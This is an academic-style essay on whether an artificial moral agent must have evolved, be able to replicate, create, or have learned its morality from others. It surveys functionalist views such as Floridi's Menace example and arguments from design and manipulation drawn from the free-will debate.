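# Whether Artificial Moral Agents Need to Evolve, Self-Replicate, Create, or Learn from Humans or from Other Machines

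## Moral agency and the four proposed requirements

A moral agent is an agent that can respond adequately to moral reasons and be responsible for what it does. Ordinary adult humans are the standard example. Hurricanes are not moral agents, and most people would also exclude dogs, although dogs act. An artificial moral agent would be a robot or program that qualifies in the same sense. Philosophers have argued for more than twenty years about whether one could exist, mostly debating whether it would need reasons, feelings, understanding or consciousness. A smaller part of the debate concerns how the machine would have to originate and sustain itself. Some philosophers hold that a moral agent must have evolved, be able to reproduce, be able to create, or have learned its morality from others. Others reply that an agent's history is irrelevant and only its present capacities count.

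### What a moral agent is

In *Artificial agency, consciousness, and the criteria for moral agency*, the philosopher Himma (2009) defines an agent as something that performs acts, which come from intentional states such as beliefs and desires. People and dogs are agents, but a tree is not, because it does not grow leaves on purpose. A moral agent is an agent that is also accountable, meaning that moral standards govern its behaviour and others may judge it by those standards.

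According to Himma, accountability requires two capacities. The first is free choice, which means at least that the agent is the direct cause of its own behaviour. If A injects B with a drug that makes B uncontrollably angry, B does not freely choose the resulting behaviour. The second is knowledge of right and wrong. The agent must have concepts like "wrong" and "permissible", understand basic principles such as the one against harming people without cause, recognise which facts make a rule relevant, and apply the rule correctly in plain cases (setting fire to a person falls under the rule against murder). *Implementations in Machine Ethics*, a survey by Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues (2020), reproduces a shorter version of the definition, which adds that a moral agent can deliberate about what it ought to do.

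Himma thinks that moral agency presupposes consciousness, because praise and punishment make sense only for a being that can feel pride or shame. Others dispute this. But the definition includes no condition about descent, reproduction or upbringing. Himma distinguishes natural agents, which exist through biological reproduction, from artificial ones, which other agents manufacture out of existing materials. He uses the distinction to classify agents, not to rank them, and Tolmeijer and colleagues note that he allows an agent to be both, as a clone is. So anyone who wants a requirement about origins has to derive it from freedom or understanding, or argue for adding it to the definition.

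*Artificial Moral Agency*, Gudmunsen's 2023 doctoral thesis at Leeds, gives a simpler definition with two conditions: the capacity to respond adequately to moral reasons and the capacity to be responsible for a sufficiently wide range of actions.

Moral reasons typically concern the interests of others. Someone who helps a neighbour out of concern responds to a moral reason, unlike someone who helps only to stop the neighbour's pestering. The agent need not be able to state the reason, so a person who cannot speak and is moved only by sympathy may still respond well to moral reasons. Responding "adequately" requires breadth, and a system sensitive to only one moral consideration would fall short. Gudmunsen suggests rough equality with human performance as a standard that nobody will consider too low, while granting that some philosophers would lower it.

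Responsibility, the second condition, requires both knowledge (the agent could reasonably have foreseen the consequences) and control. Control involves autonomy, which here means self-rule of a kind that can support blame. Engineers use the word in a much weaker sense, for any machine that runs without someone steering it.

Both conditions concern capacities, so an agent can satisfy them while doing nothing. Prometheus, for example, is still a moral agent while chained to his rock. Gudmunsen also treats moral agency as a resilient status. Children come to have it, and people can lose it through dementia or a coma, but nobody loses it between one action and the next.

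Not everyone accepts the second condition, that a moral agent must be capable of responsibility. The philosopher Christian List identifies moral agency with responsiveness to moral reasons alone, and Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders, whose criteria for agency are interactivity, autonomy and adaptability, also leave responsibility out. Gudmunsen answers that a moral agent without this capacity would be an eccentric sort, far from the human kind, and then stipulates that moral agency requires responsibility. The choice affects much of what follows, because some of the most serious arguments about origins, such as the argument that a designed machine's acts belong to its designer, depend on this condition.

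Looser uses of the term are common in computing. The philosopher James Moor's scale, as summarised by Tolmeijer and colleagues, begins with "ethical-impact agents", such as an assembly-line robot that replaces a worker. The middle levels are systems with safety built into their design and systems that reason from explicit moral premises. Only the top level, the "fully ethical agent" who can make and justify moral judgements, comes close to the sense used here. Wallach and Allen (2009), in *Moral Machines*, aim for what they call functional morality, which a machine has if it monitors its behaviour for harms it may cause and duties it may neglect. That is a sensible engineering goal, but building such a machine would not refute the view that moral agency proper requires something more.

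Moral agents also need to be distinguished from moral patients, beings whose own interests count morally. The philosopher Semler (2025), in *On Artificial Moral Agency*, describes agents as actors and patients as recipients. A baby is a patient but not yet an agent. Following Floridi and Sanders, Semler notes that the two groups might have no members in common, overlap in part, or coincide, or either might contain the other. The usual view is that all moral agents are moral patients but not the reverse. Semler sees no obvious reason to rule out an agent that is not a patient, and leaves the question open. The distinction is especially relevant to claims about survival. If a system has a stake in its own continued existence, that may be a reason to think it can be harmed, but a further argument is needed to show that it can be blamed.

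### The four claims

Put exactly, the proposed requirements are these.

1. X is a moral agent only if X's moral capacities evolved, that is, arose through variation, inheritance and selection over generations, in nature or in an artificial process of the same kind.
2. X is a moral agent only if X can replicate itself (make a working copy, including whatever does the copying) or can maintain itself (continually produce and repair the parts on which its existence depends).
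3. X is a moral agent only if X can create, that is, bring about something new that is X's own and not merely its maker's, whether a work, an idea or a value.
4. X is a moral agent only if X learned its morality from others. On one version the teachers must be humans; on another they must be, or at least may be, other artificial agents.

All four requirements are proposed as necessary conditions for moral agency, not sufficient ones. Bacteria evolve and replicate, and nobody in this debate thinks they are moral agents. The evolution and learning requirements concern how a system came to be as it is, while the self-replication and creativity requirements concern what it can do now. A philosopher who holds that only present capacities count must therefore reject the evolution and learning requirements in principle, but could accept the other two, which are proposals about which capacities matter.

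Authors do not always fit neatly under one claim. In *Can a Robot Pursue the Good?*, DeBaets (2014) lists adaptive learning among the components a machine would need to become a moral agent, along with a body, empathy in action and an orientation towards the good. This resembles the fourth claim but differs from it, because an ability to learn is a present capacity that a machine might have without ever having had a teacher.

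Looking at humans is not much help in choosing among the claims. People evolved, can generally reproduce, create things, and were brought up by other people. Since they are also the only undisputed moral agents, each of these features accompanies moral agency in nearly every known case. Semler warns that what suffices for moral agency in humans need not be necessary for it in general, and that features that occur together in humans may still be separable.

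### What kind of requirement, and on whom

The claim that moral agents must have evolved can mean at least three things. It can mean that having evolved is part of what it is to be a moral agent (a constitutive requirement), that evolution is the means of producing one, perhaps the only means that works (a causal requirement), or that an evolutionary past is evidence that a moral agent is present (an evidential requirement). A requirement may also apply either to the individual or to its lineage.

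A girl who is infertile from birth and never has a child still becomes a moral agent at the usual age. Her case refutes the self-replication requirement if it means that each individual must be able to reproduce, but not if it means that a moral agent must come from a line that reproduces, since all of her ancestors did.

The reproduction of a woman's ancestors could bear on her moral agency in three ways. Suppose an exact duplicate of her, as an adult, formed by chance from loose molecules. On the constitutive reading, the duplicate is not a moral agent, whatever it says or does, because it has no ancestors. On the causal reading, it is a moral agent. Reproduction with variation allowed selection to build brains that can grasp moral reasons, and in practice nothing else has built any, but such a brain would suffice however it arose. On the evidential reading, knowing that a girl is human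 gives us good grounds to expect that she will learn right from wrong, long before anyone has tested her. We would have no such grounds with the duplicate and would have to judge it by its conduct.

Each reading also has to be refuted differently. A single coherent counterexample, even an imaginary one, refutes a constitutive claim. An imaginary case does not refute a causal claim; an opponent must show another route to moral agency that actually works, or give good reason to expect one. An evidential claim fails only if the sign appears without moral agency, or moral agency without the sign, often enough to make the sign unreliable.

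Writers on moral agency do not always distinguish what constitutes it from what helps produce it. Semler (2025), in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, criticizes the philosopher Gary Watson for calling moral agents autonomous and accountable without specifying whether these features are instruments of moral competence or constituents of moral agency. Gudmunsen is more careful, and allows that a property might be present in all moral agents, or instrumental in producing them, without being conceptually necessary. Gudmunsen's proposal that evolution is the most promising means of making artificial moral agents is a causal claim, but it depends on the constitutive claim that a responsible agent's actions cannot have another agent as their causal source.

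The difference between individual and lineage affects the other claims too. Only populations evolve, so the first claim must concern a lineage. The fourth seems to concern individuals, since each child has to learn for itself, but this is less clear for software. If engineers train a program and then copy it, the copy has everything the original learned without having been trained itself. Whether the copy meets the learning requirement depends on whether the original's training counts as its own.

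### Evolution and learning as building methods

Evolution and learning entered machine ethics, the study of how machines might behave morally, as advice on how to build such machines. *Artificial Morality* (Allen, Smit and Wallach, 2005) discussed strategies for making artificial agents act "as if" they were moral agents. Its division of these strategies into top-down, bottom-up and hybrid approaches became standard.

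A top-down builder starts from an ethical theory and writes it into the software. A utilitarian machine, for instance, would estimate the expected welfare from each available action and pick the action with the highest total. Its builder has to decide how far ahead the machine should predict consequences. A builder who prefers duties to consequences has to specify how abstract duties apply to particular cases.

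In a bottom-up approach, the builder sets a goal or standard and lets the behaviour that meets it emerge. Wallach and Allen classify both artificial evolution and machine learning as bottom-up. In artificial evolution, the builder generates a population of varied programs, scores them, copies the better ones with small changes, and repeats this many times. In machine learning, the builder typically adjusts a single system in response to examples or feedback.

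Wallach (2007) saw promise and problems in both evolution and learning. If evolution gave humans some of their moral propensities, artificial life forms might evolve them too. But selection needs a measure, and Wallach could not see how anyone would specify the survival of the "most moral". He also noted that greed may be essential to evolution, which would undermine one supposed advantage of machines, their lack of base motives. For learning, he turned to Jean Piaget, Lawrence Kohlberg and Carol Gilligan, psychologists who studied how moral judgement develops. He thought their theories might apply to machines if someone built a machine that could develop. In 2007 hardly anyone had applied machine learning to moral development.

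Hybrid approaches combine top-down and bottom-up processes, and Colin Allen thinks people do the same. In an interview in *Ethical and Legal Aspects of Unmanned Systems* (2010), he described moral agency as a mixture of the two, often running on different time scales. A person reacts quickly, with little time for questions, and reflects afterwards in the hope of reacting better next time. Duties, consequences and dispositions all bear on the decision, and none takes priority. Allen thought machines that sophisticated were a long way off.

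None of this amounts to a requirement on moral agency. If evolved or trained machines behaved better than programmed ones, that would at most support the claim that evolution or training causes better behaviour. "Bottom-up" machines also still have a designer, since somebody chooses the scoring rule or the training examples. The published systems offer little guidance on evolution. Tolmeijer and colleagues collected 49 papers describing 48 ethical machines, but their selection rules excluded simulations in which researchers watch ethics emerge, for example from an evolutionary algorithm without validation.

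### Taking away one feature at a time

A simple way to test a constitutive claim is to describe an agent that lacks only the feature in question and ask whether it is still a moral agent. Semler applies this test to consciousness. She imagines a team that tries to build a robot moral agent and can give it every sophisticated capacity except consciousness. She argues that the robot could still act, possess moral concepts, respond to moral reasons and have moral understanding, and so could be a moral agent. The test also works for origins. In her thesis, Semler introduces TJ, an extraterrestrial who speaks English and gets along with humans, and asks whether our assessment of TJ should change if we learned that TJ came from procreation, a laboratory or a powerful magician.

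The test works only if the feature can be removed while leaving the agent's other capacities intact, which is sometimes the point in dispute. The philosopher Carissa Véliz, as Gudmunsen reports, argues that a being without feelings cannot value anything and therefore cannot act for moral reasons, so she considers the idea of a moral agent that lacks only feeling incoherent. A defender of the creativity requirement could similarly argue that an agent unable to produce anything new could not deal with an unfamiliar moral situation. The dispute would then be about whether that connection holds, which is at least a more definite question than whether moral agency requires creativity.

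Gudmunsen objects to philosophers who adjust the definition of moral agency to match popular intuition about robots, and points out that tomatoes are fruit whatever shoppers think. Gudmunsen still holds two intuitions fixed, that the average competent adult human is a moral agent and that being non-human does not by itself disqualify anything. The first rules out any requirement that ordinary adults fail, such as individual fertility. Given the second, a defender of any of the four requirements has to explain why the missing feature matters, beyond the fact that humans have it.

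## The view that only present capacities count

Functionalists about moral agency hold that a system is a moral agent if it can do certain things now, whatever it is made of and however it came about. A duplicate of an adult human would qualify as readily as the original, even if the duplicate had no past. Functionalists doubt that anyone can explain why lacking ancestors or a teacher should matter. In *A Normative Approach to Artificial Moral Agency*, Behdadi and Munthe (2020) contrast this position with what they call the standard view, on which a moral agent needs rationality, free will or autonomy, and consciousness. Functionalists require only the behaviour and reactions that defenders of the standard view would treat as signs of those inner capacities.

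Versions of this view differ greatly in what they require of an agent. Under the best-known version, a set of matchboxes can be an agent, while Semler's version requires moral understanding. Neither requires an agent to evolve, replicate itself, be creative or have a teacher.

### Levels of abstraction

The best-known version is in Floridi and Sanders's *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (2004), which argues that whether something is an agent depends on the level of detail at which we describe it. Floridi reworked the argument in a 2014 chapter, *Artificial agents and their moral nature*, and illustrated it with three people discussing an object they never name, probably a car. Anne, a possible buyer, mentions its anti-theft device and its single previous owner. Ben, who likes to tinker, mentions the replacement engine and the worn leather. Carole, an economist, talks about its market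 value and the price of spare parts. Each describes the object correctly but leaves out what interests the others.

In Floridi's terminology, an "observable" is a feature someone has chosen to track, together with the values it can take, and a "level of abstraction" is a finite, non-empty set of observables. Floridi's model for using a level of abstraction is Alan Turing's test for machine intelligence. Turing chose one level, conversation through a computer interface, and stated what would count as intelligent there, without defining intelligence in general. Floridi denies that relying on levels makes everything relative, because some levels explain more than others or fit the data better, and two people who share a level can still disagree about the facts.

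To find the right level for agents, Floridi starts with a human being called Jan. If we describe Jan only as something that produces effects on its surroundings, Jan is no different from an earthquake. Few people would call an earthquake an agent, so this level leaves out too much. Floridi therefore adds observables. He treats anything that changes as a set of states with rules for moving between them, and calls it an agent if it has three properties:

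1. Interactivity: the system and its environment can act on each other.
2. Autonomy: the system can change its state without this being a direct response to something outside it.
3. Adaptability: the system's interactions can change the rules by which it changes state.

Autonomy in this sense is very weak. Behdadi and Munthe rename it "independence", to avoid confusion with what philosophers usually mean by the word.

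### Two machines that play noughts and crosses

Floridi's main example is Menace, a machine that Donald Michie built out of matchboxes and beads and described in 1961. Menace has about 300 boxes, one for each position in noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe) in which it may have to move. Each colour of bead in a box stands for one legal move. To make a move, the operator takes a bead at random from the box for the current position. If Menace loses, the operator discards the beads taken out during the game. For each of those beads, the operator puts back two of the same colour if the game is a draw and four if Menace wins.

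If the box for the empty board holds two beads for each of the three distinct opening moves, the chance of a corner opening is 2/6. If Menace opens in the corner and wins, the box gains three corner beads and the chance rises to 5/9. If Menace loses instead, one corner bead is removed and the chance falls to 1/5. After enough games, Menace stops losing.

Someone who watches Menace play many games without seeing inside the boxes will find that it has all three properties. It exchanges moves with an opponent, the opponent's move does not determine its reply, and the way it chooses replies changes over time.

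A second set of boxes, whose operator always puts the drawn bead back and never adds or removes any, would also be interactive and autonomous. But its thousandth game would follow the same rule as its first, so it would not be adaptive and, on these criteria, would not be an agent. That would be true even if the operator had stocked it with beads copied from a fully trained Menace, in which case it would never lose either. A hospital thermostat that reads the room temperature and the patients' condition and controls the heater meets even fewer of the criteria, since it only responds to its inputs.

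| System | What the observer sees | Interactive | Autonomous | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Menace | one game | yes | yes | no |
| Menace | a long series of games | yes | yes | yes |
| Menace | the games, the boxes and the operator's rules | yes | yes | no |
| Boxes whose beads never change | a long series of games | yes | yes | no |
| Hospital thermostat | inputs and outputs | yes | no | no |

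In the third row, the observer can read the operator's rules and sees that they never change. Only the bead counts change, and those are part of the machine's state. To this observer, Menace is not adaptive and therefore not an agent. Floridi accepts this, and thinks the level with the boxes closed suits modern software, whose users usually cannot read the code. But this is an odd result for anyone who wants to know whether a particular machine is a moral agent, because publishing its source code could then end its agency. A neuroscientist with a complete description of Jan's brain might likewise find only fixed laws acting on changing states, but we would not conclude that Jan had stopped being an agent.

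Adaptability is the only one of the three criteria that resembles a learning requirement, and it does so only loosely. Menace learns from the results of its games, but Floridi and Sanders place no restriction on its opponent, which might be a child, a champion, another Menace or a machine that moves at random. The system need not learn anything moral either. Like the adaptive learning on DeBaets's list, adaptability is a present capacity. A Menace that has not yet played a game already has it, although an observer would have to watch some games to find out.

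A moral agent may not even need to be adaptable. A woman who woke up one morning unable to learn anything new, but who still knew that cruelty is wrong and acted on that knowledge, would fail the adaptability criterion. Yet it is hard to see why she would have stopped being a moral agent overnight.

### Accountability without responsibility

Floridi counts any agent as a moral agent if it can do something that causes moral good or evil. He imagines two agents in a hospital, H and W. H kills a patient, and W cures her. Both gathered information, could have acted differently, and could revise their procedures based on earlier treatments. One is human and the other is a machine, and Floridi challenges the reader to say which is which.

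Floridi replies to the objection that machines have no goals by saying that we can add goal-directed behaviour to the list, and machines will pass that test as well. He says that critics who object that machines have no intentions are relying on inner facts that nobody can reliably check in practice. He answers the objection that machines are not free by saying that an adaptive system could have acted differently had it chosen differently, and he thinks that is all the freedom his account needs.

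Floridi takes seriously the objection that nobody can sensibly hold a machine responsible. He grants that praising or blaming one would be ridiculous, but he separates responsibility from accountability. An agent is accountable for an outcome if it is the source of that outcome and the outcome is morally good or bad. It is responsible only if it also had the right intentional states. (Himma's "accountable" is closer to Floridi's "responsible".) A search-and-rescue dog that finds a missing child is the source of something good, even though the dog is playing a game. Oedipus is accountable for killing his father but not responsible, because he did all he could to avoid it.

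The dog is a better example than Oedipus. Although Oedipus is not responsible for this particular act, he can be responsible for other acts, so his case does not show that something incapable of responsibility could be a moral agent.

Accountability in this sense has practical uses. People can measure a system's conduct with a number and set a tolerance for it. For an email filter, the number might be the percentage of messages it misfiles. If the filter exceeds the tolerance, it counts as morally bad, and people can repair it, disconnect it, or delete it without a backup. Floridi points out that antivirus programs already offer much the same options for infected files.

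This reply leaves out responsibility, the most disputed part of moral agency. If a moral agent must be capable of responsibility, Floridi and Sanders have described something weaker. They make a good case that a system needs no particular history to be a source of good or harm, but they do not argue the same about deserving blame, which is what the worry about designers concerns.

### More demanding versions

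Sullins (2006), in *When Is a Robot a Moral Agent?*, sets a higher standard but still relies on behaviour. A robot must be significantly autonomous from its programmers and operators. We must be unable to explain its behaviour without ascribing to it some predisposition or "intention" to do good or harm. Its behaviour must also show an understanding of its responsibility to some other moral agent. Sullins does not require the robot to be a person.

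Menace clearly fails, because its bead counts explain every move without any reference to intentions. But the word "only" is a problem here too. A programmer with full access to a robot's code might always be able to explain its behaviour without mentioning intentions, so the condition has to mean something like "only, for practical purposes". The autonomy condition is also ambiguous. It could mean that nobody is controlling the robot now, which concerns a present capacity, or that the programmers' choices did not determine how the robot would behave, which is close to a condition on the robot's history.

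In her thesis, Semler classes Floridi and Sanders, along with Sullins's later work, as revisionist, meaning that they alter the definition of moral agency to accommodate machines. She objects that revisionists often fail to explain why the concept needed altering. She keeps the traditional standards and thinks that her imagined robot could meet them. The robot lacks only phenomenal consciousness, so there is nothing it is like to be that robot. She does require access consciousness, which means that the contents of a mental state are available for use in memory and reasoning.

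In her paper on consciousness, Semler considers the capacities one at a time. On the standard theory, an event is an intentional action if it has the right causal connection to beliefs, desires and intentions. Kaitlyn, for example, believes that Switzerland is a country and takes her passport to Zurich, but her belief has no particular feel. Thea's desire for a marker to write on the whiteboard need not feel like anything either. Some philosophers tie desire to pleasure, but Semler replies that if satisfying a desire causes pleasure, the pleasure is separate from the desire.

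A moral agent also needs moral concepts. Toddlers can act, but they are not moral agents because they lack these concepts. For Semler, having a concept means being able to use it appropriately and accurately, and she suggests that the standard may be high. Someone who can think that dogs are cute and cats are scary should also be able to think that cats are cute and dogs are scary. A moral agent should at least be able to tell moral norms from mere conventions. Concepts such as equality and democracy do not seem to involve feeling, though it is less clear whether the concept of pain does.

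The examples about Kaitlyn and Thea do not show that a being with no feelings at all could have beliefs or desires. Some of the two women's mental states have no feel, but both women are conscious. Someone who thinks, like Véliz, that nothing matters to a being without feelings will not be persuaded by the marker. The main theories of belief support Semler better, because they define belief by internal representations, patterns of behaviour or causal role, without reference to feeling.

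If her argument works, an entity's origin doesn't affect whether it is a moral agent. Semler writes that an entity that meets the criteria is a moral agent whether or not we designed it or wanted it to be one. The criteria are still not easy to meet. In the same thesis, submitted in January 2025, she concludes that existing AI systems lack the mental states needed for intentional action and have only minimal moral competence.

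### The charge that the view admits too much

An email filter that learns its user's preferences is an agent by Floridi's criteria if we observe the messages going in and out but not the algorithm. SmartPaint, a coating whose electrical properties change when vibrations threaten to crack the structure underneath, also qualifies. The theory may be mistaken if it implies that paint can be an agent.

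The step from agent to moral agent does little to remove the suspicion. Floridi counts the filter as morally charged because people value their email. He admits that Menace needs "a little contrivance". If a company used something like Menace as the opponent in a computer game, and it kept losing after a reasonable learning period, players would win too easily and the product might fail. Menace would then count as behaving unethically. But the matchboxes are the same as before, and only other people's use of them has changed. That is a strange basis for moral agency on a view that is supposed to look at the agent's own capacities.

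Floridi replies that most things are not agents at any level of abstraction, such as the magnetic strip that holds a knife to the kitchen wall. He adds that calling the filter accountable does not require anyone to scold it. The wider use of the term also lets us talk about harm that no individual human caused, as when many people and programs each contribute a little, and saves us from searching for a culprit who may not exist.

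These are real advantages, but we can have them without calling the filter a moral agent. Brey (2014) proposes the term "moral factor" for any part of a network that has moral implications, and argues that studying artefacts as moral factors is a sound alternative to attributing moral agency to them. An investigator could call a piece of software a moral factor, trace a harm to it, and demand changes to it.

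So the objection succeeds against Floridi and Sanders if "moral agent" is to keep its usual meaning. It fails against Semler, because no email filter has moral understanding. It also does not support a requirement about origins. An email filter produced by artificial evolution would be no better a candidate for moral agency than one written by a programmer, because its history would not give it the capacities it lacks.

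### Johnson's objection

Deborah Johnson (2006), in *Computer systems*, excludes machines for a different reason. She thinks the behaviour of computers meets four of the five traditional conditions for moral agency but cannot meet the other, because computers have no mental states. Even if we could construe them as having some, she argues, they would have no "intendings to act", which arise from an agent's freedom.

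But Johnson distinguishes computers from rocks because computers have a purpose built into them, which she calls "the intentionality put into them by the intentional acts of their designers". A lock, for instance, is for keeping people out because somebody made it for that. She argues that however independently future computers behave, they will still be direct or indirect products of human decisions.

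One of the two arguments here, that computers lack mental states, concerns what computers are like now, and functionalists can dispute it within their own theory. Behdadi and Munthe describe one such reply, from the philosopher Johansson. We ascribe beliefs and desires to other people based on what they do, so if a machine shows the same observable features, we should treat it as if it had beliefs and desires too. This is good advice about evidence, but it does not prove that the machine has mental states, and Johnson would say that with a machine we know where the appearance comes from.

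The claim about designers concerns a machine's origins, so it would stand even if the machine had beliefs and desires. Floridi replies that "the designer" is often no particular person. Teams write software using components whose source may be uncertain, other people test and maintain it, and sometimes another program generates it. These facts can make it hard to say whose intentions a machine reflects, but they don't show that it reflects nobody's, since a cathedral has a purpose even if nobody can list its builders.

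Learning gives functionalists a better reply. Michie intended Menace to improve, but he did not choose its move in each position, which depended on the games it had played. Johnson can say that the learned moves are still indirect products of Michie's decision to build a machine that learns. But "indirect" would then also cover the actions of children, whose parents decide to have them and set out to shape their characters. Semler remarks that humans are never fully independent of their genes, their evolution and their parents either. Johnson needs some way to separate these influences on humans from a designer's influence on a machine.

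Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf (2008), in *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents*, try to draw the line with Floridi and Sanders's own method. They imagine an artificial agent whose behaviour depends on a table, and distinguish the user's view of it from the designer's. If the table cannot change, the designer can see that the system is not a moral agent, and is fully responsible for what it does. If the system can rewrite its table, eventually nobody may be able to discern the original intentions in it. They think the designer remains responsible even then, because the constraints the designer built in have influenced how the system changed.

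That seems right about designers, but it leaves open whether the machine could also be responsible. Two people can be responsible for the same act, and a teacher who encourages cruelty does not excuse the pupil. To exclude the machine, a critic has to show that the designer's influence replaces the machine's own agency. Courtenage (2023) makes a claim of this kind in *Intelligent machines, collectives, and moral responsibility*, arguing that machines may choose their actions but are excused because their designers have already fixed the beliefs and desires behind those choices. His argument is more precise than Johnson's and easier to test, because it applies only to the extent that designers did fix those beliefs and desires.

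### Asking a different question

Behdadi and Munthe think this whole debate has stalled. They conclude from their review that participants use the key terms so differently that it is often unclear whether they disagree, and that the dispute between the standard view and functionalism is of little help to people who have to decide what to do with actual machines. They propose that we stop looking for the conditions of moral agency and ask instead how far artificial entities should take part in practices that normally assume it, such as holding someone responsible. After an accident in a hospital, for example, we would ask what is gained or lost by treating the automated system as answerable.

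Semler agrees about the confusion but thinks it is a reason to define moral agency more carefully. She also doubts that our practices can guide us without some appeal to capacities. Someone who grows fond of a voice on the telephone, and then learns it was automated, will withdraw the moral status they had granted it. With unfamiliar machines, a human-like or cute appearance can mislead us, and companies have an incentive to encourage the mistake.

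The two positions are closer than they look, because any sensible decision about including a machine in a practice will depend partly on what the machine can do. If we blame people partly so that they will behave better, there is no point in blaming the matchboxes whose beads never change. Behdadi and Munthe's question still challenges the four requirements. Suppose that two hospital systems respond in the same way to patients, to reasons and to correction, and that only one of them evolved. Someone who wanted an inquiry to treat them differently would have to say what purpose that served. They might answer that a system's origin helps to predict what it will do in untested situations, but then its history would be evidence about its capacities and not a further condition.

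## The view that a designed agent cannot be responsible

Anyone who treats two equally capable machines differently because only one of them evolved has to explain why a machine's history matters. The most developed explanation starts from brainwashing. If scientists secretly replace a woman's values, many people would not hold her responsible for acting on the new ones. Engineers decide what a robot will value, so perhaps the robot is no more responsible than she is. Hakli and Mäkelä made this argument in *Robots, Autonomy, and Responsibility* (2016) and defended it again in 2019.

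### Engineering and brainwashing

Hakli and Mäkelä noticed that when a philosopher names a capacity that robots lack, roboticists tend to promise it for the next generation. Hakli and Mäkelä therefore assume, for the sake of argument, that engineers have built a robot with consciousness, emotions, and the ability to examine its own values and keep the ones that reasons support. They think this robot might still not be responsible for its actions, because of how it acquired these capacities.

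Hakli and Mäkelä came to the question from work on groups. They think it would be unfair to hold a company itself responsible, even though it can hold a view that none of its members holds, because the members set it up for their own purposes and carry out everything it does. The same argument does not quite work for robots, which can act without anyone continuously controlling them. Hakli and Mäkelä therefore needed an argument about how people build the robot, and found one in the work of the philosopher Alfred Mele.

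Mele describes two philosophers, Ann and Beth. Ann works twelve hours a day, seven days a week, and enjoys it. Beth is equally talented but cares more about other things, for reasons she has thought through over many years. Their dean wants Beth to be like Ann. When persuasion fails, he hires psychologists to find out what drives Ann, and brainwashers to erase Beth's competing values and install Ann's. Beth now works as hard as Ann, loves it, and fully approves of her new life when she reflects on it.

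Mele concludes that Ann is autonomous and Beth is not. The two women are now psychologically alike in every relevant respect, so the difference must lie in how they became that way. Hakli and Mäkelä think a robot's character resembles Beth's more than Ann's.

Unlike a new robot, Beth had values of her own before the brainwashers arrived. Mele addresses this difference with another case, in which a devil creates an agent with certain values already in place. The agent's psychology leaves it no voluntary way to get rid of these values or seriously weaken them. Mele calls such values compelled, even though the devil did not override anything.

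According to Hakli and Mäkelä, robots are in this position, and learning does not change that. A robot that learns by trial and error needs a reward function, a quantity it tries to maximise. Without a goal of this kind it would do nothing, not even learn. Somebody has to supply the goal, which then guides everything the robot learns. They contrast the robot with a soldier's son who grows up with his father's values, becomes a mercenary, goes through a crisis and ends up as a peace activist. They doubt that we can even imagine a robot doing the same.

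It is hard to deny that some goal has to come first. But whether the robot could shed that goal depends on its design, since engineers could let it rewrite its own goals. A more serious problem is that people also start life with attitudes they did not choose and cannot shed, such as an aversion to pain. Hakli and Mäkelä add that compulsion, as Mele understands it, need not come from an agent. If so, a baby's aversion to pain also looks compelled, and it guides much of what the child later learns.

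Hakli and Mäkelä reply that outside influences can determine an agent without removing its autonomy, depending on the kind of determination. In the 2019 paper, as Gudmunsen quotes it, they say that an agent can be autonomous in a deterministic world if its choices come from its own authentic goals and values. This implies that some histories are acceptable, but not which ones or why. Their stated aim was only to find support for the common intuition that robots are not responsible, but their claims vary in strength. They first say that a robot with all the right capacities would "not necessarily" be a moral agent, and then that robots cannot be morally responsible, because other agents design and program their characters.

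### Agents designed from the start

Gudmunsen states the argument as the Design Hypothesis, which holds that design always deprives an agent of the autonomy it needs to be responsible. Something is designed, in this sense, if someone intentionally made or altered it to have a function and that function explains much of what it does. So a geneticist who changes one gene in an embryo to protect the future person from cancer has not designed that person. Dogs are a borderline case, because breeders' aims explain much of their behaviour.

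Mele's zygote case is a closer model for a designed agent than Beth, since nobody designed her. Diana, a goddess in a deterministic world, wants a certain event to occur in thirty years. She knows the laws of nature and the complete state of the world, so she can work out which zygote to assemble in a woman named Mary. The zygote grows into Ernie, a reasonable and self-controlled man who, thirty years later, thinks carefully and decides to do something that brings about the event. In an extended version, Diana plans everything Ernie will ever do.

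In *On the manipulator-focused response to manipulation cases*, De Marco and Cyr (2024) compare Ernie with Bernie, who is exactly like him except that Bernie's zygote formed in the ordinary way. Many people feel that Ernie is less responsible than Bernie for the same act, or not responsible at all.

No engineer has Diana's knowledge. The second in a series of four cases by the philosopher Derk Pereboom has more realistic designers. A team of neuroscientists programs a man named Plum at the beginning of his life so that his reasoning is often, though not always, selfish. They intend this to lead him one day to kill a man named White, and it does. Plum can generally regulate his conduct by moral reasons, and no irresistible desire drives him to kill. Pereboom thinks Plum is still not responsible. He adds that it cannot matter whether the programming took place a few seconds or forty years before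 the killing.

The philosopher Bartek Chomanski discusses artificial people whose programmers give them an overwhelming desire to serve humans. Such a servant might be able to reflect on its desires, but it would be very unlikely to choose another career. Chomanski criticizes the programmers as manipulative, and he uses an account of autonomy on which an agent's history does not matter. Gudmunsen adds that if Ernie and Plum lack autonomy because of their histories, the servants do too.

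Courtenage supports the argument about designers, discussed earlier with Johnson's, by comparing design to covert manipulation. A covert manipulator works through what people want, so they willingly do what the manipulator has planned and never feel forced. Courtenage grants that the machine chooses, but Hakli and Mäkelä doubt that its actions are fully its own.

### Is there a relevant difference?

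These cases come from the debate about free will, not the debate about robots. Incompatibilists, who think that nobody can be responsible in a deterministic world, use them to argue that Ernie is not responsible, and that Bernie is not either, because his life was just as determined. Compatibilists think people can be responsible even if determinism is true, so a compatibilist who excuses Ernie but blames Bernie has to explain the difference between them.

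Harry Frankfurt and Gary Watson think there is none, and hold Ernie responsible. Frankfurt writes that "it is what we are, rather than the history of our development, that counts." Watson allows that many designed agents would not be responsible, but only because their designers had failed to give them the necessary capacities. This view is simple, and it would allow roboticists to design responsible agents. But it also implies that Beth, the day after the brainwashing, is as autonomous and responsible as Ann, which is very hard to accept.

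John Martin Fischer avoids this problem by treating manipulation and design differently. In Pereboom's first case, the neuroscientists manipulate Plum directly when he is an adult. Fischer thinks Plum is not responsible there, because the process that produces his behaviour is not his own. In the second case, Fischer thinks the process is Plum's own, because he has never had any other. Pereboom's *Responses to John Martin Fischer and Dana Nelkin* compares this position to Leibniz's theology, in which God determines what people will do, but only at the start. Fischer's view would allow engineers to build a responsible robot from scratch, but if hackers later overwrote its values, the robot would not be responsible for what it did next.

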